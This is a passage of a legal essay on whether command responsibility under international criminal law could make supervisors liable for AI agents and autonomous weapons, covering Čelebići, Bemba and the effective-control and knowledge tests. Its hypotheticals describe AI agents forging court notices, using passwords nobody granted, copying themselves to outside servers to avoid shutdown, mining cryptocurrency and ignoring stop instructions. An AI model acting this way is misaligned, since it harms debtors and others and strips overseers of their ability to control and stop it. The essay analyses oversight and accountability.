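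Article 28(b) limits a civilian superior's liability to crimes that concern activities under the superior's responsibility and control. Suppose a company guards a wartime prison camp, and one of its guards spends his Saturdays off duty with a militia that burns villages. The site manager learns of this and keeps him on the rota, although dismissing or reporting him might have saved the next village. The manager is not liable under Article 28(b), because the raids had nothing to do with guarding the camp. An army officer who learned the same about one of his soldiers could not use this defence.

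The case is harder if the guard goes on these raids in a company truck with a rifle from the company's store. On Kortfält's account the raids would probably still be private, since the guard is neither at work nor doing anything for his employer. But the manager controls the issuing of rifles, and Musema's judges found that he could have acted against the misuse of factory vehicles. If the manager knows what the rifle is for, it seems better to treat the raids as within his responsibility as a superior. Otherwise a manager could regularly arm employees who are part-time militia members and avoid liability as their superior, although a prosecutor might still charge him with aiding them.

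An AI agent has no free time, so a new civilian rule would not need the limit to protect supervisors from liability for an agent's private life. It could still need one where responsibility is divided. In the credit department, the supervisor sets the agent's goal, the IT department decides which accounts and passwords it can use, and an outside developer may update the model. If the agent enters a debtor's accounts with a password that only the IT department could have withdrawn, the supervisor was responsible for the task but did not control the access. A rule that copied the phrase "effective responsibility and control" would require both, and might leave neither department liable. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the deployer to name one person with the power to suspend the whole agent.

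### The reasons for leniency

The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (1998) lists several reasons the American delegate at Rome gave for treating civilian superiors differently from military commanders. The delegate said that civilians lack military discipline, with its criminal penalties, that some governments cannot even dismiss an official, and that civilian superiors are responsible for their subordinates only at work. The delegate also said that a commander is in charge of a lethal force, whereas a civilian is in charge of "what might be termed a bureaucracy". The delegate thought the danger of a lethal force justified punishing a commander for negligence, which would otherwise go against the usual principles of criminal law.

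Other delegations were divided. China opposed any extension to civilians, arguing that the doctrine came from trials of military commanders who clearly had control. Israel wanted civilians, like commanders, to be liable for what they ought to have known. Belgium also preferred equal treatment but accepted the American text as a compromise. Australia cited Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, as a civilian who was far from an ordinary bureaucrat. Article 28 partly addresses that concern by holding anyone who effectively acts as a military commander to the same standard as commanders.

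The American draft would have made civilian superiors liable only if they actually knew of the crimes. Within two weeks, an informal working group had added conscious disregard of information. On the Record (1998), a newsletter that covered the conference, attributed the remaining difference between civilians and commanders to the fact that civilians may have less control over their subordinates. Ronen considers the distinctions in Article 28 neither absolutely necessary nor workable.

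Weak disciplinary powers are a poor reason for leniency towards a supervisor who can stop, restrict or replace an AI agent at will. Such a supervisor can cut off the agent's access to payments and replace its model within a day, without a disciplinary hearing or a ministry's approval. Most officers have less control over a disobedient platoon. Punishment in the ordinary sense means little for software, but the threat of punishment was useful to commanders mainly for preventing crimes, which a supervisor can do more directly. The argument about private life does not apply either.

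The argument from lethal force holds up better. An agent that chases invoices can do serious damage, but it is not an armed force, and on the American reasoning its supervisor should not go to prison for carelessness. The same reasoning would favour a stricter standard for agents that control hospital equipment or a power grid. Lawmakers who followed it would base the standard on how dangerous the agent's work is, and much less on whether the supervisor is a soldier or a civilian. The general objection to criminal punishment for negligence would remain in either case, though it is weaker against a fine or a professional ban.

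This assumes that the supervisor can actually intervene. An employer may assign a clerk to watch forty agents but give someone else the permission to suspend them, or may make it clear that any interruption will count against the clerk. Like Hirota, the clerk can then do little more than complain to those who have the power, and complain again when nothing changes. The Tokyo judges expected a minister to go as far as resigning. Expecting the same of a clerk would be harsh, and it would let the employer who withheld the permission shift the blame to the clerk.

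## Whether an AI agent can be a subordinate that commits a crime

The subordinates in the decided cases, such as soldiers, tea workers and broadcasters, were all people, so no court had to decide whether a subordinate could be anything else. Under existing law, the supervisor of an AI agent can bear command responsibility only if the agent counts as a subordinate and is capable of committing a crime. Otherwise, either the supervisor is not a superior in the legal sense or there is no underlying crime for the supervisor to answer for. Lawyers have argued about both requirements mainly in connection with weapons, where the harm can at least amount to a war crime.

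### The comparison with a soldier

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that existing law can cover a machine's acts. The paper is about programs that attack computer networks and choose their own targets. Its example is Stuxnet, a worm that got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, made the centrifuges spin too fast and fed the operators false readings. The plant's network was not connected to the internet, so whoever sent the worm could not direct it once it was inside.

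A commander who launches an autonomous program in wartime in order to harm civilians is an ordinary perpetrator. A commander is harder to hold liable if the program had a lawful aim but attacked a civilian system on its own, because the commander neither intended the attack nor knew it would happen. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore turn to command responsibility.

They start from what makes a soldier a subordinate. Soldiers make their own decisions, but within a system of training, orders, supervision and correction. An autonomous weapon, they argue, operates within the same system. Its commander can instruct it, restrict its targets, monitor it and withdraw it. They acknowledge that commanders control soldiers through personal and institutional means and weapons through technical ones, but still conclude that the relationship between commander and weapon "resembles and replicates" the one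 between commanders and soldiers.

A soldier's disobedience may be evidence that the commander lacks control. Buchan and Tsagourias reason that a weapon that does something its commander did not want is still acting within the command, because it has processed the order differently rather than refused it. They make an exception for a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal entirely outside the command. By this test, a debt-collecting agent that forges court notices would still be a subordinate, since the forgery is a means of collecting the invoices. An agent that copied itself to an outside server to avoid a shutdown probably would not be, so their theory excludes some of the conduct that people fear most from AI agents.

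Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between weapons and subordinates. Additional Protocol I refers to "persons" under a commander's control, and legal commentators read the "forces" in Article 28 of the Rome Statute as organised armed forces, groups and units. Spadaro considers the power to withdraw a weapon or limit its targets weak evidence that the weapon is a subordinate, because commanders have that power over everything in their arsenal.

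Spadaro also argues from the purpose of command. Training assumes that soldiers have common sense and basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter them when training fails. An officer who delegates authority gives it to someone who can bear responsibility for using it, and must still oversee that person. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so an officer who gives it a task has not delegated authority in this sense.

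The howitzer comparison is weaker than it looks, because a howitzer does not choose what to fire at. Supervising an autonomous system resembles supervising a soldier in some ways, more so for today's office agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and report back. People seem to sense this resemblance. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. But a court has to apply the wording of the treaty, which suggests that a subordinate is a person. The resemblance is a reason to consider changing the law, but it does not show that the law already covers machines.

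### A wrongful act without a guilty mind

Even if a court accepted a machine as a subordinate, it would still have to find an underlying crime. A crime normally consists of a prohibited act and mens rea, the mental element, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around the difficulty of attributing mens rea to a machine.

One view is that a machine can have mens rea. Under the Rome Statute, knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will normally follow. On this view, a weapon that has recognised a target and is programmed to destroy it is aware of both the circumstance and the result. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, takes the more common position that AI lacks the conscious awareness that criminal responsibility requires.

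Buchan and Tsagourias prefer to argue that, for command responsibility, the wrongful act alone should count as the crime, without mens rea. Their example is a subordinate who has an excuse. Criminal lawyers distinguish a justification, such as self-defence, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, such as mental illness, which leaves the act unlawful but frees the person from blame. If a severely ill soldier kills civilians and the commander could have prevented it, the commander does not escape punishment even though the soldier may. Buchan and Tsagourias treat the machine like that soldier.

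Spadaro replies that excuses apply only in exceptional cases, whereas a machine can never form the required mental element. The underlying crime must have all its elements, including mens rea, which implies that somebody is to blame.

Permanence probably does not make the difference. A commander who armed an incurably ill soldier would hardly deserve more leniency than one who armed a briefly delirious soldier. The analogy's main weakness is that an excuse removes blame but often leaves intent. A soldier who hears voices telling him to shoot prisoners still intends to shoot them. His case shows that a commander can be held responsible for a killing when the killer is not to blame, but it does not show that this holds when nobody intended the killing, which is what Buchan and Tsagourias need.

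They would do better to combine their two arguments and say that the weapon knows and intends in the statute's sense but, like the ill soldier, cannot be blamed for what it does. Spadaro would answer that mens rea implies blame. But if it always did, the ill soldier would lack mens rea too, and the commander who let him kill would go free. The dispute would then depend on whether a machine can know or intend anything. The case that it can is somewhat stronger for an agent that writes out a plan to forge a court notice than for a worm that matches patterns in a control system. Still, Reed and colleagues warned that an agent's account of its reasons may be unrelated to how it decided, and Coco reports that the dominant position in international law is against holding AI criminally responsible.

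Dropping mens rea also makes it hard to tell which acts are crimes. Civilians die in lawful attacks on military targets and through honest mistakes. The war crime is intentionally directing an attack at civilians. Buchan and Tsagourias describe directly targeting a civilian network as "a wrongful act in itself", but "targeting" already implies an aim. The same problem arises in office work, where a false invoice may be a fraud or a typing error, depending on what the sender knew.

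Buchan and Tsagourias further support their view by noting that a commander can be liable without knowing exactly who committed the crimes. They argue that nobody can then establish the offenders' mens rea, but a court can infer from a row of bound bodies that unidentified soldiers killed on purpose. Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that the doctrine covers incomplete crimes, but an attempt requires intent too. Their best remaining reason is that command responsibility punishes the commander's own neglect of duty, not the subordinate's crime. Lawyers disagree about whether that is right, but if it is, the subordinate's guilt matters less.

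### "Digital subordinates"

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) applies the idea to systems that recommend targets and leave the decision to a person. Its main examples are Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. Gospel proposes targets, including homes, and Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 for their similarity to militants. According to press reports cited in the paper, Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men, and up to a tenth of its identifications were wrong. Analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each identification, mainly checking that the person was male.

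Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat autonomous AI systems as "digital subordinates" without waiting for a new treaty. Commanders traditionally have a duty to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations, and discipline offenders. For an AI system, Scharf and Bazzy take training to mean designing and testing the system and correcting its errors, and intervening to mean monitoring it with the power to halt it. Disciplining software makes no sense, so they would instead discipline its "human counterpart", the people to blame for its design or use.

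Scharf and Bazzy also extend the term "commander" to developers, procurement officers and operators. A programmer who chooses a threshold or a set of training data can affect thousands of targeting decisions, and so may have more influence than any officer in the field. They therefore regard each of these people as commanding a different layer of the system.

The proposal moves discipline onto humans on the grounds that these systems are not sentient and do not make decisions autonomously. This reason undermines the rest of the proposal, because the comparison with a soldier was plausible only if the system could make decisions. The analyst who approves a name after twenty seconds is the one who acts, and is already a human subordinate. A commander can be liable under existing law if analysts knowingly approve unlawful strikes, and calling the software a subordinate does not create a crime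 if the analysts committed none.

The broad definition of "commander" is even harder to defend. An official who bought a targeting system two years ago may have no power to stop tonight's strike. Buchan and Tsagourias, who accept machines as subordinates, still exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorise a weapon, because these people lack effective control over it. They would include a programmer outside the chain of command only in very exceptional circumstances, such as when the programmer and the operational commander jointly control the weapon. Scharf and Bazzy are right that design choices can matter more than anything an operator does. But if everyone from the programmer to the buyer is a commander, it is less clear who should have stopped the system.

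They also propose accessory liability, with the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator". This faces the same obstacle, because, as Coco points out, aiding requires a crime to aid, and a fully autonomous system acting alone does not commit one. Aiding better fits someone who builds a system that other people use to commit crimes.

Coco gives the example of a general who knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The general deploys it in a city anyway, and it destroys a school, killing dozens of children and teachers. The general is plainly at fault, but Coco finds it unclear whether command responsibility would apply, because the weapon is not a legal person and has no criminal intent. For similar reasons, Coco calls classifying AI systems as subordinates "problematic". The general might still be guilty as a perpetrator, which doesn't require a subordinate,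 if deliberately accepting such a risk is enough under the applicable law.

### When a person misuses the system

Buchan and Tsagourias, Spadaro, and Coco accept that command responsibility applies when a human subordinate uses an AI system to commit a crime. Suppose a sergeant deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against a crowded market, and the company commander knows of the plan and does nothing. The sergeant has committed a war crime, and the commander can be liable as if the sergeant had used a rifle.

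This route fails if the sergeant is honestly mistaken. If the weapon identifies the market as a fuel depot and the sergeant believes it, the sergeant did not intend to attack civilians. There may then be no war crime for which the commander could be responsible as a superior, even if better training would have prevented the strike. Spadaro explains that a level of autonomy that prevents the operator from forming the required mens rea also shields the operator's superior from liability. The same applies to a programmer's superior. For that superior to be liable, the programmer's work must also have caused the crime and be sufficiently linked to the armed conflict.

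How often this happens depends on the crime's mental element. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and the ICC's appeal judges require virtual certainty that a future consequence will occur. Some crimes require less. Additional Protocol I penalises certain "wilful" attacks, which can include reckless ones according to the ICRC's commentary, so a sergeant who ignored obvious doubts might be guilty of such a crime.

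Spadaro argues that a first malfunction puts both the operator and the superior on notice. A commander who then lets a subordinate commit crimes with the faulty weapon can be liable for failing to prevent them. The commander may also have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed. But the malfunction is better evidence of what the commander knew than of what the operator intended. An operator who knows that a system mistakes one market in fifty for a depot is still far from virtually certain that the next strike will hit a market. Under the stricter test, which requires virtual certainty, several such mistakes could occur without anyone committing a crime.

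Perversely, a commander who reads the test reports and withholds them from the sergeant can avoid command responsibility, because the uninformed sergeant commits no crime. If the commander was virtually certain that civilians would die, a prosecutor could instead argue that the commander committed the crime through another person, which the Rome Statute covers "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". A commander who carelessly left the reports unread would probably escape liability under both rules.

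A civilian rule that required a guilty human subordinate would have the same gap. If a clerk in the credit department tells an agent to log in with stolen passwords, the clerk is the offender, and the rule could make the clerk's manager liable for tolerating it. If the agent finds and uses the passwords unprompted, the clerk may have committed no offence. Cases in which the clerk is innocent will probably be common, because employers use agents so that clerks don't have to follow every step.

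### The negotiations in Geneva

States have agreed on little about autonomous weapons beyond the principle that people remain responsible for them. Most of the discussion takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapons. In 2019, a group of government experts working under the convention affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Coco also cites the experts' draft text of 18 December 2025 for this principle. Under the US military's law of war manual, the rules on attacks likewise "impose obligations on persons", not on weapons.

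Buchan and Tsagourias can fully accept this principle, because it rules out blaming a machine in place of its commander and they want to hold the commander liable. It therefore does not settle the dispute about subordinates. Another principle from 2019, against anthropomorphising autonomous weapons, is a more direct objection to their comparison with soldiers, but it is a political guideline and does not specify how a court should read Article 28.

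A treaty could have given clearer answers. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss what *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) had earlier said could form the basis of a future instrument. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

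Russia and the United States pressed for weaker wording, as they had in September, when the expert group adopted a diluted report. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the delegates considered a text that kept "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three they were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

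Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

The outcome does not change command responsibility. Even a binding protocol might not have changed the meaning of "subordinate", and it would have covered weapons, not agents that collect debts. States could also change the doctrine by amending the Rome Statute, or gradually through their army manuals and military penal codes. Until they do, anyone who argues that Article 28 covers a machine's acts has to rely on its 1998 wording.

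### What a new civilian rule could leave out

Several of these objections disappear if lawmakers use the doctrine only as a model. The argument about "persons" and "forces" concerns the meaning of existing treaties. A new statute could apply to anyone whom a deployer assigns to supervise an AI agent, without calling the agent a subordinate. The statute also wouldn't need a guilty clerk between the agent and the manager, or a duty to punish the agent.

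The problem of the machine's mens rea also disappears if the statute names a kind of harm instead of an underlying crime. Lawmakers would have to describe that harm without referring to anyone's state of mind, for example as "sending a document that falsely appears to come from a court" rather than as "fraud". The description also could not be too broad, since a rule against all false statements would cover every payment reminder that states the wrong balance. The statute could cover only serious damage from acts that would be crimes if a person did them knowingly. This comes close to the wrongful act that Buchan and Tsagourias propose, but a legislature can adopt such a definition openly, while a court would have to stretch a treaty's wording to reach it.

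Spadaro opposes changing the doctrine, even by treaty, because this would unfairly make anyone in "putative control" of a machine liable as a superior without enough personal fault. Spadaro would prefer to ensure that a human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible. Lawmakers could partly address the concern about fairness by requiring proof that the supervisor knew of the danger, or ignored clear signs of it, and had the power to act.

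Spadaro's view that an autonomous weapon is still a weapon raises a different doubt about a civilian rule, because an AI agent may be equipment too, and the law already deals with people who handle dangerous equipment carelessly. A rule modelled on command responsibility would then have to add something to ordinary negligence, perhaps by requiring a particular person to watch the agent, stop it when necessary and report what it has done, even when somebody else built it or gave it the task.

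## The effective-control test

A rule requiring someone to stop an AI agent makes sense only if that person can. In international criminal law, the corresponding requirement is effective control. Judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out the standard test in the case of the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. Applying it, they acquitted a rich and influential man and convicted another who had no letter of appointment.

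### Delalić and Mucić

In 1992, guards at the camp murdered and tortured Bosnian Serb prisoners. Prosecutors charged Zejnil Delalić and Zdravko Mucić, among others, as the guards' superiors.

Delalić was a businessman who had returned from abroad that spring and used his money and contacts to support the local war effort. According to the ICTY's trial judgment (1998), the municipality's civilian war council appointed him "co-ordinator" between itself and the armed forces. He arranged supplies, transport and electricity, and co-signed an order to reopen a railway line. He also signed release forms for prisoners, but on behalf of the commission that investigated them. At the end of July he took command of a military formation, but the camp was not part of it.

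The prosecutors listed things Delalić could have done about the camp, from giving orders to complaining to higher authorities or resigning. They argued that it was enough to show he could have done any one of these and had not. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a co-ordinator mediates between people and does not command them. They saw Delalić as a "well-placed influential individual" who had no subordinates at the camp.

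Mucić's lawyers relied heavily on the lack of any document appointing him camp commander. The judges looked instead at how people behaved around him. One witness recalled that guards stopped mistreating two prisoners when they heard Mucić was coming. He had an office in the camp and a complete list of the detainees, and he arranged transfers. A journalist testified that Mucić had given permission to film there. His lawyers claimed that discipline was far better when he was present and that he had ordered the guards not to mistreat anyone. The judges treated this as a concession that he had authority over the guards.

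The judges concluded that Mucić had been the camp's de facto commander since about the end of May, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. They did not regard his deputy, Hazim Delić, as a superior, and convicted him only of crimes in which he had taken part himself.

### Control and influence

In February 2001, the appeal judges upheld Delalić's acquittal and Mucić's responsibility as a superior. The summary they read in court, published as the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Čelebići Case* (2001), refers to an ability to "prevent or punish" the crimes, where the trial judges had written "prevent and punish". The "or" would make the test easier to apply to AI agents, since a supervisor may be able to prevent what an agent does but cannot punish software.

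The ICTY's appeal judges said that a court may presume that a superior with formal legal powers has effective control, unless the evidence shows otherwise. Someone without an appointment must have substantially similar powers in practice to be held responsible as a superior. Control can be indirect, so a general may be responsible for soldiers several ranks below, but only if the general could actually have stopped or punished them.

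On appeal, the prosecutors argued that "substantial influence" over the offenders should be enough. Among other cases, they cited that of Akira Muto, Yamashita's chief of staff, whom the Tokyo tribunal held responsible for atrocities in the Philippines because he was in a position to influence policy. But in the High Command case, American judges had said that a chief of staff has no command authority and can only bring crimes to the commander's attention. The ICTY's judges found the old cases too inconsistent to support a rule based on influence. They also gave no weight to a Rwandan trial judgment that had accepted such a rule, because it relied on a misreading of the Čelebići trial judgment, the one under appeal.

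Even giving orders does not always amount to control. The ICTY described Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, as a civilian with "tremendous influence" who sometimes issued orders to troops. The judges still found that he lacked effective control, according to excerpts collected by Case Matrix Network.

The boundary is less clear for a person who can only report crimes. The power to report could be enough in the Aleksovski case, but being able to complain did not make Delalić a superior. The difference is probably that a superior reports on existing subordinates to someone who can be expected to act. An employee has something close to control if they can phone a colleague and have an agent switched off within minutes, but no control if the only channel is a mailbox that nobody reads.

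### The Bemba indicators

In 2016 the ICC judges who tried Jean-Pierre Bemba listed ten signs of effective control from earlier cases. The appeal judges later overturned his conviction. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of these signs fit autonomous weapons. The table gives the closest counterparts for an AI agent in an office.

| Sign of control | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Official position and actual tasks | The supervisor's assignment and daily work with the agent |
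| Power to issue orders | Instructions: power to set and change the agent's goal |
| Capacity to ensure that forces follow orders | Logs, tests and technical limits, and evidence that the agent keeps to its instructions |
| Capacity to move units or change the command structure | Power to decide which agents may launch or direct others |
| Power to promote, replace, remove or discipline members, and to start investigations | Replacement of the agent or its model, and inspection of its records. **No counterpart** for promotion or discipline |
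| Authority to send forces into action and withdraw them | Permission to enter particular systems, and shutdown |
| Independent access to communications equipment and weapons | Permissions: control over passwords, accounts and software tools |
| Control over finances | Budget: limits on spending and computing time |
| Capacity to represent the forces in dealings with outsiders | **No counterpart** |
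| Representing the movement's ideology, with a public profile | **No counterpart** |

The Bemba judges also listed four signs that control is missing, and all of these have a counterpart.

| Sign that control is missing | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Someone else has exclusive authority over the forces | Only another department or company can direct or suspend the agent |
| The forces disregard orders | The agent carries on after an instruction to stop |
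| The chain of command is weak or does not work | Stop instructions do not reach all the agents |
| Intermediaries prevent the commander from exercising control | A coordinating agent or an outside firm stands between the supervisor and the agents doing the work |

Spadaro objects that the list is largely about human beings, since ideology, outside representation, promotion and discipline don't apply to machines. Losing ideology and representation matters little here, because they help a court identify the real leader of a militia that keeps no records, whereas a company can usually look up who may direct an agent.

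The lack of discipline is a more serious gap, because fear of punishment restrains soldiers even when no officer is watching. Technical limits partly fill this gap, since an agent without access to the payment system cannot make payments even when nobody is supervising it. But these limits cover only what somebody anticipated, and an agent may find a password that nobody meant it to have.

A court infers control from these signs and does not have to tally them. Better evidence is often available for software. The Čelebići judges had to rely on testimony to decide whether guards obeyed Mucić, but an employer can check who had permission to suspend an agent at a given time and run a drill to see whether the agent stops. The drill matters more than the permission, because permission to use a stop button that does not work is only formal authority.

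### One employee and twenty-one agents

Suppose that on Friday afternoon an employee in the credit department asks a coordinating agent to chase 2,000 overdue invoices. The coordinating agent launches twenty more agents and assigns each a hundred debtors. The agents run on the employer's systems, but the model they use to work out their next steps runs on its developer's computers and is reached over the internet. On Saturday morning, several of the agents start sending forged court notices.

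The employee can tell the coordinating agent to stop, which takes a few seconds. If that agent passes the instruction on and the others obey it, the employee controls all twenty indirectly, much as a captain controls a platoon through a sergeant. If the twenty already have their lists of debtors and never check for new instructions, they will keep writing to debtors after the coordinating agent stops. The problem gets worse if the agents recruit others. Reed and colleagues warn that these recruits may be untrustworthy, and the employee may not know they exist.

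The employer's administrator can disable the agents' accounts, block outgoing mail, revoke passwords and cut the connection to the model. This would stop all twenty agents, probably within minutes of the decision to act. But on a Saturday it may take hours to reach the administrator. Unless told of the problem, the administrator would see only that the agents were sending a lot of letters, which is their job.

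The developer can refuse to answer requests from the employer's account. Without the model, the agents cannot decide what to do next, although emails they have already scheduled may still go out. The technical step can be quick. OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But the paper describes how OpenAI manages its own most capable models, so the figure does not show how quickly a customer could have an agent stopped. It also excludes the time before the order is given. A developer who received a complaint about forged notices would first have to find out which customer's agents were responsible, and might then have to choose between halting all of that customer's work and waiting for more information.

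None of the three can retract a notice that a debtor has already read. A stop that takes ten minutes is quick enough for an agent that sends one letter an hour, but nearly useless for one with 2,000 letters ready to send.

Several people can have effective control at the same time. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that the law recognises parallel command structures, in which each person's responsibility depends on the control that person had. In the case of the Bosnian Croat general Milivoj Petković, excerpted by Case Matrix Network, judges held that the responsibility of other superiors does not release the accused. So if the employee and the administrator could both have stopped the agents, neither could escape responsibility merely by blaming the other.

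It is harder to say whether the developer is the agents' superior. The developer has the material ability to stop them, perhaps more completely than anyone else, but so does the company that supplies electricity to the building, and nobody would call that company their superior. This problem rarely arises with human subordinates, because the ability to stop them usually comes from a position above them. Delalić could perhaps have cut off the camp's supplies, but the guards would still have been there with their prisoners. With software, anyone who can cut off what it runs on can stop it, even if they have never given it an instruction.

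The test therefore requires more than the ability to stop an agent. The Čelebići judges also required a relationship of subordination, writing that the law "does not know of a universal superior without a corresponding subordinate". Buchan and Tsagourias similarly argue that programmers within the chain of command would hardly ever have effective control in the legal sense, because they keep the weapon working but do not choose its objectives or decide when to deploy and withdraw it. By the same reasoning, an ordinary developer is not a superior of its customers' agents. That conclusion is weaker if the developer has promised to watch for misuse and step in, because it has then taken on part of the supervision.

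A new civilian rule could give the developer a narrower duty, such as acting promptly when a deployer asks it to stop an agent. Reed and colleagues favour dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the organisation that uses the AI remaining primarily responsible. They also cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that whoever is accountable needs knowledge and control at the same time. Here the employee would immediately recognise a forged notice but might be unable to stop the next one, while the developer could stop it but has no reason to look. The employer could combine knowledge and control fairly cheaply by giving the employee a working stop button, or at least a telephone number that someone answers at weekends.

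### Unexpected methods and outside goals

Buchan and Tsagourias distinguish an unforeseen method, such as the forged notices, from a "rogue" goal. This distinction is also about control, which they say is lacking over a rogue weapon. An AI agent that used the employer's servers to mine cryptocurrency for itself would be rogue in this sense.

This distinction does not match the Čelebići test very well. The administrator might be able to stop the cryptocurrency miner in a minute, and would then have the material ability to prevent what it is doing. An agent pursuing its assigned goal inside a closed network may be beyond anyone's reach. Buchan and Tsagourias partly recognise this. They accept that a commander may lack effective control over a weapon that is still carrying out its orders, for instance if it acts too fast to supervise or enters a network that the commander cannot contact.

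The Čelebići case shows that people can act against a superior's wishes and still be under the superior's control. Mucić's lawyers argued that the guards who beat prisoners were disobeying his orders and hiding it from him. The judges still convicted him, because the guards obeyed when he was there. The Bemba list includes disobedience only as one sign that control may be missing.

For an AI agent, it makes more sense to ask whether it would have stopped when told to. An agent that keeps working after a stop instruction, or moves somewhere the supervisor cannot reach it, is out of control even if it is still chasing invoices. This test also avoids arguments about the agent's goal. If one of the twenty agents copies the list of debtors to an outside server because the employer's own server is slow, a lawyer could describe that as a means of doing the job or as the agent's own project, but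 neither description establishes whether the employee could have prevented it.

If an agent escapes control partway through a task, the supervisor cannot be expected to stop it after that point, but remains answerable for what it did while a stop instruction would still have worked.

### The incentive to give up control

The test can perversely expose a careful supervisor to liability that a careless one may escape. Suppose one employee has effective control because she reads each batch of letters before it goes out and can halt all twenty agents. A colleague lets the coordinating agent launch other agents without restriction, never asks for the power to stop them, and leaves them unattended over the weekend. If both sets of agents send forged notices, the first employee may be liable for missing them, while the colleague can argue that there was no control to exercise.

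The incentive also affects supervisors who keep some control, because the law expects less of them if they keep less. In the judgment on Radovan Karadžić, quoted by Case Matrix Network, the judges said that the degree of a superior's control helps to determine which measures the law expects.

Armies are rarely tempted to give up control of their troops, because an officer whose troops no longer obey cannot fight. But an employer's AI agents may do good work on most days even if no one can interrupt them, and paying people to watch them is expensive. The employer still has reasons to stay in control, since a runaway agent can waste its money or lose its customers. A liability rule should add to those reasons, but the effective-control test works against them by making liability depend on having control.

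One reply is that giving up control was itself the fault. A driver who falls asleep cannot steer, but can still be legally at fault for setting off while exhausted. Buchan and Tsagourias similarly argue that reasonable commanders do not deploy a weapon if they have no control over it, cannot reliably predict what it will do, or have not tested it. They add that the commander's duty to control continues after the weapon is released.

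As an account of existing law, this reply works only in some cases. Buchan and Tsagourias's remark about reasonable commanders comes from their discussion of what a commander should have known, and a superior's foresight cannot substitute for control, which is a separate element. They also report that courts have required the superior to have control when the crimes take place or, under an early ruling in the Bemba case, at least when they are about to. Suppose the careless employee gives up the power to stop the agents on Friday, when there is no sign of a crime, and the forgeries begin on Saturday. The employee never has control while a crime is under way or visibly about to begin.

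The outcome could be different if the same agents had forged a notice the week before. The employee would then have had control on Friday and reason to expect another forgery, so giving up the power to stop the agents would be a failure to prevent it. Prior fault can therefore make a supervisor responsible if they ignored a warning and then gave up control, but not if they were careless from the start.

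Lawmakers could close this gap by creating a duty to keep agents stoppable. They would have to decide how much control is enough, because every useful delegation gives some of it up. A single time limit would not work well. Thirty-five seconds is far stricter than necessary for an agent that sends one letter an hour, but an agent that makes a hundred payments a second could make 3,500 in that time. A better rule would require that someone can stop the agent before it does serious damage, and would limit its speed or spending where nobody can react in time. The duty would also have to allow cutting off outside control for good reasons. A hospital may isolate its network to protect patients, for example, but could still give someone inside the building the power to stop the agents.

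The duty to keep agents stoppable should fall mainly on the deployer, which chooses the system and grants the permissions. A civilian rule could borrow the presumption in the Čelebići appeal and presume that a deployer controls its own agents unless it proves otherwise. A deployer that proved it had put agents to work with no means of stopping them would also prove that it had broken this duty. The same presumption would be much harsher on the employee, because a clerk with the title of supervisor would have to prove that they lacked a power that only the employer could have granted.

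## The knowledge test

A supervisor who can stop an AI agent is at fault for not doing so only if they had a strong enough reason to act. The knowledge element of command responsibility determines how strong that reason must be. Legal texts contain four standards of knowledge. The choice among them matters a great deal for AI agents, because a supervisor may have good statistics on how often the agents break the law without knowing which task is going wrong.

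### The four standards

The standard most favourable to the superior requires actual knowledge of the crime. Captain Medina's jury had to apply this standard. Actual knowledge meets the knowledge requirement in every version of the doctrine. The pre-trial judges of the ICC (2009), deciding whether to send Jean-Pierre Bemba to trial, listed circumstances from which a court can infer it, including the number of crimes, their duration and similarity, and the commander's location and means of communication. A working reporting system is also evidence that the commander knew.

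The Rome Statute's standard for civilians is slightly harder for prosecutors to meet. Under Article 28(b), a civilian superior is also liable if they "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. The information must be clear, and the superior must have known of it and ignored it.

"Had reason to know", the standard of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, is easier for the prosecution to prove than actual knowledge. In the Čelebići appeal, the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges held that the superior must have had information available that would have put them on notice. The information need not prove or even mention a crime, and the superior need not have read it, but it must show a need to investigate further.

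The strictest standard is "should have known", which Article 28(a) applies to military commanders. The ICC's pre-trial judges described it as a form of negligence, so it can cover a commander who received no warning because he never tried to find out.

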